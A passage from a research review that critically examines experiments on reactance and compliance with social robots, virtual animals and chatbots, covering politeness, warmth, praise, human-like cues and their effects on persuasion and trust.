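| Copied head movements, praised compliance | 2.52 | 0.62 | 1.57 |

Reactance was about 0.41 points lower for the third robot, the most interactive, than for the first. People wrote fewer objections to the third robot, and this decrease in negative thoughts accounts for about 0.38 points of the difference. Anger was about the same for all three robots and accounts for less than 0.03 points.

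If these averages are simple counts per person, the 21 participants wrote about 29 negative thoughts about the control robot, 21 about the second robot and 13 about the third. The difference between the control robot and the third is then about 16 thoughts, which could arise from just four participants each writing four fewer. Each person also met all three robots, which removes some differences between people but makes it easy for them to compare one robot with the next.

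In the experiment on faces, anger dropped a lot and negative thoughts changed little, the opposite of the pattern with mimicry and praise. Yet both papers report their result as lower reactance. On Dillard and Shen's intertwined model, anger and negative thoughts should usually rise and fall together, but in each experiment only one of them changed much. Because a friendly face seems to have reduced anger and mimicry with praise seems to have reduced negative thoughts, neither finding is good evidence for the other.

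The timing of the praise is also a problem, because a robot that praises at random will sometimes congratulate people who have just rejected its advice, which could make it seem sarcastic or broken. The control robot may therefore have been unusually bad rather than neutral. If so, the experiment shows that mistimed praise provokes objections but provides little evidence about whether well-timed praise prevents them. Comparing the first robot with the second doesn't settle this either, because the second added mimicry and also lacked the random praise.

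The third robot has a different problem. It praised participants only when they followed its advice, so their own choices determined how much praise they heard, and those who followed none of the advice heard none. The participants who heard the most praise probably had the fewest objections to begin with.

A fairer control would praise each participant at the moments when another participant had earned it. Both would hear the same amount of praise, but only one would hear it in response to their own behaviour. Another version of the robot could praise people for any choice, including a refusal. If praise for refusing reduced objections just as well, the benefit would come from responsiveness. If only praise for complying reduced them, the robot would be rewarding obedience, which is much less attractive in an assistant.

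The praise did not make people more obedient, as compliance did not differ between the three robots. Some researchers infer reactance from behaviour. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* treats it as a lower likelihood of following a robot's advice. By that definition the three robots provoked the same reactance, although the questionnaire showed a difference. The framework sensibly recommends backing up behavioural data with questions, and the 2019 results suggest that it is just as necessary to back up questionnaire answers with behavioural data.

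### Why the results disagree

Five comparisons from the Eindhoven experiments show how the results conflict.

| Change to the adviser | Reactance | Robot before the change? | Do the new cues respond to the user? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text gains a picture or film of a robot (2011) | Higher | No | No |
| Minimal robot replaces text (2018) | Lower | No | Apparently not |
| Robot gains movement, expression and intonation (2018) | Higher | Yes | Apparently not |
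| Friendly face replaces an unfriendly one (2018) | Lower | Yes | No |
| Mimicry and timed praise replace random praise (2019) | Lower | Yes | Yes |

The choice of baseline probably affects the size of the results, but it cannot explain the reversals by itself. Adding a robot to plain text might raise reactance, for example, while improving an existing robot might lower it. But the first two comparisons both start from text and go in opposite directions, and the third starts from a robot and goes in the opposite direction to the one this explanation predicts.

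The difference between static and interactive cues is a better explanation. Users might see a robot's extra movement and emotion as a performance when these cues don't respond to them, and as attentive when they do. This would explain why more cues raised reactance in 2018 and lowered it in 2019, but not why unresponsive cues softened commands in 2017. Only the 2019 experiment tested responsive cues, and it had 21 participants and a control robot that may itself have been annoying.

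Unlike the other experiments, the face experiment kept the number of cues the same and varied how pleasant the robot looked. A count of cues doesn't distinguish a smile from a scowl, so it is a poor way to predict people's reactions. Some of the disagreement may disappear if researchers compare robots by what their behaviour expresses rather than by how social they are. An enhanced robot that looked eager to win might provoke more reactance than a minimal one, while one that looked relaxed might provoke less. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2018, but researchers could easily test it by having people rate the robots' expressions.

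Involvement cannot easily explain why the effect of social cues on reactance reversed between studies. Greater involvement strengthened the effect in the 2018 experiment, so less involved participants in other studies should show a weaker effect, not the opposite one. Involvement could explain the reversal only if social cues reduced reactance among less involved people and increased it among more involved people, which the 2018 experiment did not show.

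The topic of the advice may matter more. People already have habits and preferences about their laundry and may see a robot's advice as meddling, but few have views on what an alien in a game should drink. When the game has one correct answer and a prize for finding it, advice looks like help, so even a bossy robot takes away little freedom. This could explain why a robot's picture raised reactance in the washing-machine study while a minimal robot lowered it in a game, but it can't explain why results differ between games.

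Chance can also affect the results. With 36 people per group, as in the face experiment, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation. They would need about 85 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the typical effect of forceful wording on anger. Small experiments miss many real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Researchers can also test combined scores, two separate components and differences by gender, which gives them many opportunities to find a difference by chance.

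So the reversals may not need a clever explanation. The Eindhoven studies are fairly good evidence that robots can provoke reactance and that an unfriendly face makes people angrier, but they don't reliably show whether adding social cues raises or lowers reactance. They also all come from the same university, their research teams overlap, and several use similar games. An experiment could settle the question by giving a text adviser and several robots the same advice, varying pleasantness separately from responsiveness, measuring freedom threat, and recruiting several times as many people.

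### Virtual animals that ask without words

An experiment from Japan tested agents that gave no verbal instructions. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, Sumi and Osawa (2026) gave 16 students headsets that made a virtual dog, cat or horse appear in the real room. The animals tried to get the students to feed them, throw away some trash, or stop using a phone. In the trash task, an animal looked at the student, made a sound, walked to the trash, looked back, and then looked from the trash to the bin.

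Each student met seven versions. The dog, cat and horse each appeared once with movements typical of its species and once with movements common to all three. The seventh was a dog that only barked.

The students reported little resistance to any version. Average reactance ranged from 1.81 to 2.88 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between versions in any task. Sumi and Osawa suggest that people saw the animals as needing help rather than as giving orders. The students' explanations fit this. Of the 53 reasons they gave for feeding an animal, 22 concerned emotion or empathy, such as the animal looking hungry or sad.

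This is a null result from 16 people, with resistance measured by a single question. It does not contradict the Eindhoven finding that a scowling robot made people angry, because the virtual animals looked angry only to get the student's attention, before looking sad or needy. The experiment did not include humanoid robots or text, so it does not show that animals provoke less reactance than either.

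A hungry-looking dog can also put pressure on someone without making them feel resistant, as a real dog does when someone eats dinner in front of it. An appeal for sympathy may create a sense of obligation, much as an unrequested favour does. A student who felt guilty enough to feed the dog might still have answered the question about resistance with a 1. Asking whether people felt obliged to help would have been more informative.

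The most useful comparison is with the dog that only barked. In each of the trash and feeding tasks, only 3 of the 16 students recognised what the dog was meant to be asking for. When the animals used their full range of movements, between 14 and 16 students understood the trash task and between 9 and 16 understood the feeding task. Reactance was similarly low in all these cases. Most students could hardly resist the barking dog's request because they had not recognised it, but most of those who met the more expressive animals understood the request and still did not much mind.

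The animals had to make their aim clear, because students could comply with a request only if they worked out what to do. Nobody fed the dog that only barked, while 8 to 10 of the 16 students fed each of the others. An assistant that recommends a phone contract, however, can succeed without the customer noticing its attempt to influence them.

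## Experiments on whether human-like cues make people comply

Compliance means doing what someone asks while being free to refuse. In the Eindhoven games, robots with different social cues provoked different amounts of reactance, but in most cases people followed their advice about equally often. Experiments with other machines and requests have found clearer effects on behaviour, although the researchers mostly recorded what people did rather than whether they felt pushed.

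### A small request before a large one

The foot-in-the-door technique gets people to agree to a large request by asking for something small first. Freedman and Fraser (1966) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Compliance without pressure*. According to Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, the experimenters began by ringing housewives with a short survey on what they used around the home. In a second call, three days after the first, they asked to send a team round for two hours to look through the cupboards. These women were about twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request.

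The usual explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from what they have just done. Someone who has answered a few questions concludes that they don't mind this sort of research, and refusing the next request would feel inconsistent. Nobody has told them they must do anything, so Brehm's theory gives little reason to expect reactance.

Adam and colleagues tried the technique with a bank's chatbot. Their 153 German participants had to ask it whether a debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Some participants had first received a smaller request, to rate the chatbot from one to five stars.

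The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The plain version started the task immediately. The human-like version greeted participants, introduced itself as Alex, called itself "I", asked how they were and whether they had used a chatbot before, and adapted its replies to their answers. The table shows how many participants agreed to fill out the questionnaire.

| Chatbot | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
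| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like ("Alex") | 84% | 95% |

In Adam and colleagues' experiment, human-like cues raised compliance from 63% to 84%. This made participants about a third more likely to comply, which is a large increase for a name and some small talk. Adam and colleagues describe participants as almost four times as likely to comply, but that figure is an odds ratio.

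Participants who met Alex also reported a stronger sense of human contact, which statistically accounted for part of the rise in agreement. However, they reported it after they had said yes or no. Alex's request was also more personal. Alex asked for help to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for help to improve the interaction in general. Some participants may have done Alex a favour that they wouldn't have done for a bank's quality department.

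The evidence for the small request is much weaker, because the researchers removed 22 people who refused it. These were presumably among the people least willing to help, and similar people remained in the groups that never received a small request. If half of the final sample, about 76 people, received the small request and 86% of them agreed to the questionnaire, counting the 22 removed people as refusing the questionnaire too would lower that rate to about 67%. The other two groups averaged about 74%, so on these assumptions, asking for a rating first reduced the share of people who agreed to the questionnaire.

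The researchers also dropped 97 of the 308 people who started because they failed at least one of two checks. Participants had to say whether the chatbot had given its name or asked how they were, and whether it had requested their evaluation twice. This exclusion matters more for the question of awareness because it removed people who overlooked Alex's friendly touches. Those who received both requests knew that the chatbot had asked twice, and most of them agreed anyway. They may still not have recognised the star rating as a tactic, and Adam and colleagues did not measure reactance.

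The researchers had expected the small request to work better when the chatbot seemed more human, but found no significant evidence that it did. *(Un-)persuasive robots* (Boos, Schauer and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on how human-like cues affect the small-request technique when a robot uses it.

### Filler words on the telephone

Truck drivers deciding whether to take a load have more at stake than the bank's customers, whose chat ended whichever button they pressed. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a large Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot calls drivers about orders.

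For some drivers, the chatbot used interjections and filler words such as "um". These raised the probability of a response by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9%, and the probability that the driver intended to accept the order by 10.1%. The effects are smaller than Alex's, but they come from people at work who had not volunteered to talk to a chatbot.

The filler words may have made the chatbot more pleasant, or they may have led drivers to think that a person was calling. Drivers do seem to care whether the caller is a person, because disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call lowered the probability of a response by about 11%. But the human-like touches also improved results when the chatbot had disclosed what it was, so drivers mistaking it for a person is probably not the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that drivers trusted the more human-sounding voice, citing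 their finding that drivers were more likely to give it information.

That means the acceptance figure understates the influence of the filler words, since a platform that knows more about a driver can make more tempting offers later. Call records can't show whether drivers minded. A driver who stayed on the line 25% longer may have enjoyed the conversation, or may have been too polite to interrupt a voice that sounded unsure. Hesitation can also annoy people, as Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) found in *Polite But Boring?* with a text chatbot that stumbled and let slip criticism of users' choices.

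### Gestures, fear and authority

In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) had a humanlike robot make suggestions with vocal cues, bodily cues, both or neither. Participants followed the suggestions significantly more often when the robot used such cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones. The study had only 32 participants across the four versions, so the difference between bodily and vocal cues needs a larger test. The researchers also measured how persuasive the robot seemed. This comes close to measuring awareness, but listeners can find a speaker persuasive without realising that the gestures are part of the reason.

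Emotional behaviour can speed compliance too. In *Improving Request Compliance Through Robot Affect* (Moshkina, 2012), a humanoid robot asked people to evacuate during a mock search-and-rescue exercise. They responded earlier and faster when the robot showed nervousness and fear nonverbally. People may reasonably have taken this behaviour as a sign that the robot had detected danger, so the effect probably has little to do with liking the robot. The robot's fear was relevant to the decision to evacuate, whereas Alex's question about how the customer was feeling was not relevant to the customer's decision.

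Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto found in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021) that a robot got its way less often when it was in a position of authority. If people responded to robots as they respond to other people, it should have got its way more often. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, they tested 32 people aged 18 to 41 with Pepper, a social robot made by SoftBank. For half of the participants, the robot was the experimenter and the researcher wasn't in the room. For the other half, a human researcher was in charge and introduced the robot as a helper.

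Each participant did three tasks twice. In one round the robot paid them for correct answers, and in the other it fined them for wrong ones. OpenGov Asia reports that the robot was generally less persuasive as an authority than as a helper. Saunderson and Nejat conclude that persuasive robots should behave as peers and offer positive incentives.

Reactance might explain this. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* suggests that men are more defiant towards authority and may have felt that the robot threatened their status or autonomy. Participants may also have doubted that a robot should be in charge, which is a judgement about legitimacy rather than a reaction to lost freedom. Another possibility is that people listened to the helper because a human researcher, whom they regarded as an authority, had introduced it and so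 vouched for it. A version in which a human introduces the robot as the boss and then leaves would help to separate these explanations.

*Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments in which robot salesclerks seemed less sincere when they were more human-like, which affected consumers' attitudes and behaviour. The result fits Friestad and Wright's model, in which people discount charm once they recognise a motive behind it, such as making a sale. A bank's chatbot that asks for feedback has no such obvious motive, which may be why its charm worked so well.

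Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots*, collected 54 papers and sorted the factors that make robots persuasive into five main categories. Averaging the effect of human-like cues on compliance across all of them would mean little, because people have quite different reasons to heed a gesture, a show of fear and the role of experimenter.

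### Feedback that people believed was random

The media equation implies that people will respond to a social machine even when they don't think there is a mind behind it. Midden and Ham (2012), in *The Illusion of Agency*, tested this by having a robot comment on people's energy use, with remarks such as "Your energy consumption is too high", while they did tasks on a washing machine. Some participants were told that a person controlled the robot, some that it controlled its own feedback, and some that the feedback was random. Others received factual, non-social feedback.

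Participants used less energy with the robot's feedback than with the factual feedback, regardless of what they had heard about the robot. They seem to have understood the introductions, because they ascribed the least agency to the robot with random feedback. So they apparently knew that its remarks were worthless but still responded to them.

If that is right, recognising an empty message gives little protection against it. But the robot's remarks differed from the factual feedback in content as well as source. "Too high" is a judgement, and it may remind people to save energy even if it appears on a screen with no robot nearby. The result would be more convincing if the factual feedback had included the same judgement. Failing to find a difference between the three introductions also doesn't prove that none exists. And because the experiment measured energy use, it can't show whether participants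 resented the criticism while they turned the temperature down.

### Giving a reason for an unwelcome change

*Don't touch that dial* measured both reactance and willingness to comply in a smart-thermostat experiment. The researchers asked 500 Americans to imagine that their utility company had given them a thermostat called SEM, pictured as a humanoid character with a neutral face. Each participant then received a notification that the thermostat might change, would change, must change or had already changed the temperature. The new setting was either in the middle of the participant's preferred winter range or two degrees below it.

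Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to accept the new temperature. "Must" produced clearly more anger than "might" (2.00 versus 1.37 on a five-point scale), but the wording did not significantly affect acceptance.

Angrier participants were much less likely to accept the change (a correlation of −.55), but anger probably did not cause all of that reluctance. If it had, the extra anger from "must" should have lowered acceptance by nearly half a point, and with 125 people in each of the two groups, the researchers would probably have detected such a drop. More likely, anger and refusal often shared a cause, such as disliking the temperature or having a strong general tendency towards reactance.

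Some participants also saw a justification, a line of text that gave only the current weather (50°F, 45% humidity and a 6 mph wind). When the new temperature was outside their preferred range, this line raised average acceptance from 2.82 to 3.46. When the new temperature was within the range, acceptance was about 3.7 with or without the line, apparently because people wanted a reason only for a change they didn't like.

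The researchers attribute the effect of the justification to reduced reactance, because the effect disappeared when their statistical models accounted for reactance. Their own result for "must" makes this hard to accept. Replacing "might" with "must" raised anger, negative thoughts and perceived threat more than leaving out the justification did, yet people still accepted the thermostat's change. The weather report may have worked another way, perhaps by making the thermostat seem competent or the change seem temporary.

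The notification hardly justified the change, since it didn't explain why mild, slightly breezy weather calls for a colder house than the owner wants. If people accept an unwelcome change because a notification contains something that looks like a reason, any assistant could use the same trick to get them to accept a more expensive contract. An experiment could test this by comparing a relevant explanation with an equally long but irrelevant one. It would also need a real thermostat, because participants in this study didn't experience the colder temperature.

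Every participant saw the same humanoid figure, so the results don't show whether its face made "must" more irritating or the weather report more persuasive.

### Not noticing, not understanding and refusing

*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos et al., 2022) divides a person's response to a robot's cue into three steps: perceiving the cue, understanding it, and choosing whether to act on it. A request can therefore fail at either of the first two steps, before the person has had a chance to resist it. Failure at each step calls for a different remedy.

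If people don't notice a robot's flashing light, its designers should add a sound before they try a brighter light. If people hear a beep but don't know what it means, the robot should state its request in words. If they understand the request and still refuse, making it louder or clearer is unlikely to help. The robot could instead be friendlier, justify the request, or show that it gives something back.

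Boos and colleagues illustrate this by combining data from two earlier experiments in which a robot used a cue to ask people to let it go first through a narrow passage. About 97% of people noticed the cue, and all of them understood it. Of those who understood, 24% would give way when the robot's task was about as urgent as their own, and 73% would when it was slightly more urgent. If everyone noticed the cue, the share of all participants who understood it and would give way would rise from about 23% to 24%. Making the robot's task slightly more urgent raises that share to about 71%.

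The framework is less helpful for identifying reactance, because its model of behaviour classes anyone who understands a cue and acts against it as reactant. But a customer who declines a seven-minute questionnaire because she has a bus to catch isn't trying to restore a freedom. Boos and colleagues accept that people can refuse without any of the negative feelings of reactance.

They also cite a stricter definition from research on warning systems, which compares behaviour with and without the system. Let A be an action, N the fact that it is necessary, and S the presence of the system. Then:

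- Compliance: P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S)
- Reactance: P(A | N and S) < P(A | N and not S)

By this definition, people show reactance only if they take a necessary action less often with the warning than without it. This excludes the customer with a bus to catch, but the test works only for actions that people sometimes take unprompted. Hardly anyone fills in a bank's questionnaire unasked, so a chatbot's request can't lower the rate much further. The comparison would therefore look the same whether the 37% who refused the plain chatbot were furious or busy.

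Under the framework, we would expect about half of people to act in line with a cue by chance if they neither notice nor understand it and it arouses no feelings either way. This is reasonable at a narrow passage, where someone has to go first, but not for most requests. When Sumi and Osawa's virtual dog only barked, few students understood what it wanted, and none of them fed it.

Compliance can be as hard to interpret as refusal. Boos and colleagues describe an experiment by Ghazali's group in which a robot recommended one of two charities, and neither compliance nor reactance predicted whether participants intended to use the robot again. The participants had no reason to prefer either charity, so they could follow the robot's advice without having a high opinion of it. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) question whether compliance shows trust, as researchers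 have often assumed. There is good reason to doubt that it does, since people can comply out of indifference or while irritated, as the thermostat owners did when they accepted the change.

The framework also has no category for influence that people fail to notice. An action counts as compliance only if the person perceived the cue, understood it and decided to follow it. This definition suits a robot that needs to get through a doorway, because hiding its goal would not help it. Hiding the goal may help a shopping chatbot a good deal. If the chatbot describes a sponsored product a little more warmly than the rest, and a customer buys the product without noticing the difference, the purchase counts as neither compliance nor reactance.

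## Experiments that vary a chatbot's tone and warmth

A text chatbot has no face or voice, so it conveys friendliness almost entirely through words. It can hedge or give the user a way to decline, which are forms of what Brown and Levinson called negative politeness, or it can praise the user, which is a form of positive politeness. It can also express sympathy, show that it understands the user's problem, or agree with whatever the user thinks, and its designers can give it a human name and portrait. People loosely call all of these warmth, but they don't all have the same effects.

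### Politeness and felt pressure

Cox and colleagues asked 158 Americans to imagine being someone about to break a good resolution. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure has decided to eat more healthily but now wants fast food for dinner. Other scenarios involved sleep, money, travel, saving water and voting. Each participant got two scenarios, one personal and one about society. Participants told a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o what they planned to do, and it replied with one or two sentences.

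The chatbot used one of three styles. Told of a plan to eat a burger, fries and Coke, the direct version replied, "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke." The polite version began, "Have you considered perhaps opting for a meal rich in fresh fruits". The researchers called the third style verbal leakage, because it seemed to let slip a criticism and then backtrack. It began, "Um, so you're planning to skip all those healthy... options", and ended by suggesting a vegetable wrap.

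Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7 and described how the reply had affected their plan. A researcher who did not know which chatbot each participant had used sorted these descriptions.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Freedom threat | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
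| Rated persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers that expressed an intention to change | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |

The polite chatbot made participants feel the least angry and the least threatened. They also rated it the most persuasive, but its rating of 3.44 was below the midpoint of the scale, so they didn't find any of the three very persuasive.

All three chatbots were told in their prompt to "correct" the user's plan and were given the behaviour to promote. Some people who used the direct version sensed this. One thought it had "an agenda", and another wrote that it "seemed to have its mind made up". The polite version had the same aim, but people tended to describe it as offering advice, and one wrote that it "had no intentions". The threat score therefore reflected the chatbot's wording rather than its aim, so a company could lower its assistant's score without changing the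 assistant's aim.

The polite chatbot, however, openly suggested a healthier meal, and participants were free to ignore it. Most of them probably noticed the influence and didn't mind it. They couldn't see that the prompt had fixed the chatbot's goal in advance, but this did them little harm because their character had already resolved to pursue the same goal. The same gentle wording could promote the most profitable of three phone contracts, and a buyer who didn't know about that goal would have more to lose.

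Lower reactance probably explains only part of why the polite chatbot was more persuasive. The polite chatbot scored 0.81 standard deviations higher than the direct one on persuasiveness and 0.70 lower on anger. If anger reduces persuasion as much here as in the pooled studies of written messages, the difference in anger would account for only about 0.16 of the 0.81.

The reasons the chatbots gave may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two were free to add them. One polite message, for example, mentioned reducing the user's carbon footprint. The experiment therefore compared a bare order with a polite suggestion that might include a reason. Cox and colleagues point out that participants commented on style more than content, but people don't always know what persuaded them. Giving the same reason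 in all three styles would show how much of the difference is due to style alone.

Verbal leakage provoked about as much anger as the direct style, yet participants rated it somewhat more persuasive. Some enjoyed it and compared it to a sarcastic friend, while others found it rude. It also made participants feel guiltier than the polite style did. One participant wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". As with the hungry-looking virtual dog, a scale about freedom may not capture this kind of pressure.

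The statistical analysis appears to treat each participant's two conversations as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The gaps between the polite and direct chatbots are large enough to hold up in a corrected analysis, but the smaller advantage of verbal leakage over the direct style may not be.

The polite chatbot also bored people, who called it "bland" and "generic". One expected to "probably just forget about it". Cox and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping users engaged. Their evidence that politeness reduces engagement is limited, because the polite message did about as well as the others at grabbing attention and making people stop and think.

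Boredom would matter more with an assistant that someone uses every day. After dozens of suggestions that begin "have you considered", a user may stop reading them. She would then report no anger or threat, but the assistant wouldn't influence her either. A low reactance score in long-term use could therefore mean that users have stopped paying attention, which an experiment with a single exchange can't test.

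The stated intentions are hard to trust because the scenarios were imagined, and giving up an imaginary burger requires no real sacrifice. Having so little at stake may also have weakened participants' reactance. Even so, one participant wanted to watch imaginary television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Another objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

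### Praise and emojis that made an assistant less persuasive

A polite chatbot persuaded best in that experiment, but a warm one did not persuade well in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The study's 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

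Participants then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they answered both questions again. The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In its warm versions, it also praised the participant's question and added emojis. In its tailored versions, it explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so.

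| Assistant | Confidence in experts before | Confidence after | Fall | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Tailored | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm and tailored | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 56% |

The neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone reduced this effect by about 7.7 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, after adjustment for differences between participants. Tailoring alone reduced it by a similar amount. Yazan and colleagues report that combining warmth and tailoring restored the lost persuasion, because the combined assistant did not differ significantly from the neutral one. But it also did not differ significantly from the warm-only or tailored-only assistant, so it is safer to place its effect between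 theirs and the neutral assistant's.

It is also uncertain whether warmth makes a chatbot less persuasive. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth made a difference of only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than those it found, so it may have exaggerated them. It is good evidence that praise and emojis do not reliably persuade people, but weaker evidence that they usually backfire.

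Neither cue had a detectable effect on decisions, but a yes-or-no question can hide small differences in opinion, because people whose confidence falls by 4 points and people whose confidence falls by 11 may make the same choice. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 166 rejected it after the conversation, while only 11 of the 116 who had rejected it switched to approval. Some might have changed their minds without any conversation, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice to show how many. Still, such a lopsided shift suggests that the assistant had a strong influence, even in its neutral version.

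Tailored answers were about 21 words longer than untailored ones. The extra words were mostly analogies and references to the participant's background, which added no information about the budget, and irrelevant material can dilute an argument. When the researchers controlled for length, the effect of tailoring alone was no longer significant.

Length cannot explain the whole pattern, though. Warm answers were no longer than neutral ones, yet they persuaded less. Tailoring added the same number of words to warm and neutral answers but made only the neutral ones less persuasive. The warm and tailored answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant after adjusting for readability. Because changing the style also changed length and readability, no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects. Padding the neutral answers with 21 equally irrelevant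 words would be a better test.

Praise and emojis are also crude signs of warmth. The assistant opened its answers with one of three stock compliments, such as "Great question", regardless of how good the question was. It often praised participants for questions they hadn't written, because the researchers had supplied a list of questions to ask. The emojis may also have looked out of place in a discussion of flooding. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which smileys in formal messages made senders seem less competent without making them seem warmer.

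Participants rated the warm assistant 5.37 out of 7 for warmth when it was not tailored, and the neutral one 4.24, which is already above the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared an ordinary, fairly pleasant assistant with a conspicuously cheerful one. It provides little evidence about an assistant that notices what is worrying a user and responds to it.

Under Friestad and Wright's model, the compliments may have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The researchers consider this possible, but they did not measure reactance or ask whether the assistant seemed manipulative. Participants could tell which position the assistant was arguing for, but were never told, even afterwards, that the researchers had instructed it to argue against the experts.

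Familiarity with AI did not seem to protect people. Those who said they knew more about terms like "token" and "hallucination" were more likely to side with the assistant in their decision, although they rated its honesty and integrity lower. People can understand how a language model works without knowing what a particular assistant is for. They also estimated their own knowledge, so their estimates may partly reflect confidence.

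*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), by the same three researchers, found signs of the opposite effect in a quiz. The 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions with a chatbot that was right about half of them, and they could check its answers online. The warm version began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, much like the flood assistant. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose its answer.

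Warmth increased agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The effect for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the effect across all questions. If warmth did anything, it probably made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. It didn't significantly change how many questions they got right or how likely they were to check.

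The two tasks may explain why similar compliments had different effects. In the quiz, the chatbot answered a factual question and had no obvious stake in the answer. In Harborview, it argued against experts participants already had a fair amount of confidence in. Participants may therefore have taken the compliments as politeness in the quiz but as a persuasion tactic in Harborview. Neither experiment measured suspicion, so this explanation is untested.

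### Emotional support and a human-like profile

Kim and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling the human touch*, varied how much emotional support a GPT-4-based chatbot offered in a mental health setting, and whether its profile looked human-like or machine-like. More support lowered reactance, particularly when the profile was human-like. People with lower reactance told the chatbot more about themselves, and those who disclosed more were more likely to adopt healthy ways of coping with stress.

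It is less obvious what people would be resisting here than when a chatbot tells them to eat vegetables. Questions about private matters may threaten people's freedom to keep things to themselves, and sympathy may make the questions feel less like an interrogation. Alternatively, a cold reply may simply hurt someone in distress, causing anger without threatening any freedom, much as a scowling robot seems to have done in Eindhoven.

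The links from reactance to disclosure and from disclosure to coping are also correlational. People who liked the conversation may have resisted less and disclosed more for that reason alone.

Disclosing more can help users but, as with the truck drivers, it also gives the chatbot more information to use in persuading them later. A user may never feel that she is giving anything up, because she is only talking about her week.

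Kim and Wang found the clearest benefit when a chatbot combined a human-like profile, which is a static cue, with emotional support, which is interactive. This fits the idea that people judge a human appearance by whether the behaviour matches it. The result does not show that adding a portrait to an unsupportive chatbot would help.

### Warmth, competence and trust

The studies so far do not establish how much people trust a warm chatbot. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined this in more than 2,000 interactions between Google's Gemini 2.0 and 115 people, most of them young adults. For about half the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the others, they varied its cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and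 affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings).

Each participant rated all nine combinations on seven-point scales. The table gives the average change in rating when a quality rose from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness | Closeness to the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | +2.31 | No clear change | +0.41 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 | +0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 | +0.24 |
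| Affective empathy | No clear change | +0.49 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's competence raised trust almost four times as much as its warmth did. Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human and the relationship feel closer. Trust increased when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's view, but not when it appeared to share the user's feelings.

Competence also reduced frustration about three times as much as warmth did (2.16 points versus 0.74).

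Nearly all of the gain in trust came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth. Going from medium to maximal added only about 0.06 points. This may be why praise and emojis didn't increase trust in the flood assistant, whose neutral version people already found fairly warm.

The comparison between warmth and competence is imperfect. The chatbot's prompt listed trustworthiness and sincerity as traits of warmth, so some of the extra trust may have come from those traits rather than from friendliness. Participants also rated more competent chatbots as warmer. Nobody had to act on what the chatbot told them, so the ratings can't show whether a trusted chatbot would have changed anyone's mind.

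### Why the experiments seem to disagree

An assistant can be polite without being warm. Hashemi (2025), in *Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving*, found that people were more willing to follow advice from a chatbot that used formal language. Dressing the chatbot's avatar formally made no difference. The formal wording scored higher on negative politeness, which affected reactance and willingness to follow the advice. Respectful distance may therefore reduce felt pressure about as well as friendliness does.

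A second experiment in the same thesis complicates the case for politeness, because direct language had no effect of its own on whether people would follow the advice. Advice that matched preferences they had already expressed aroused less reactance, and people were more willing to take it.

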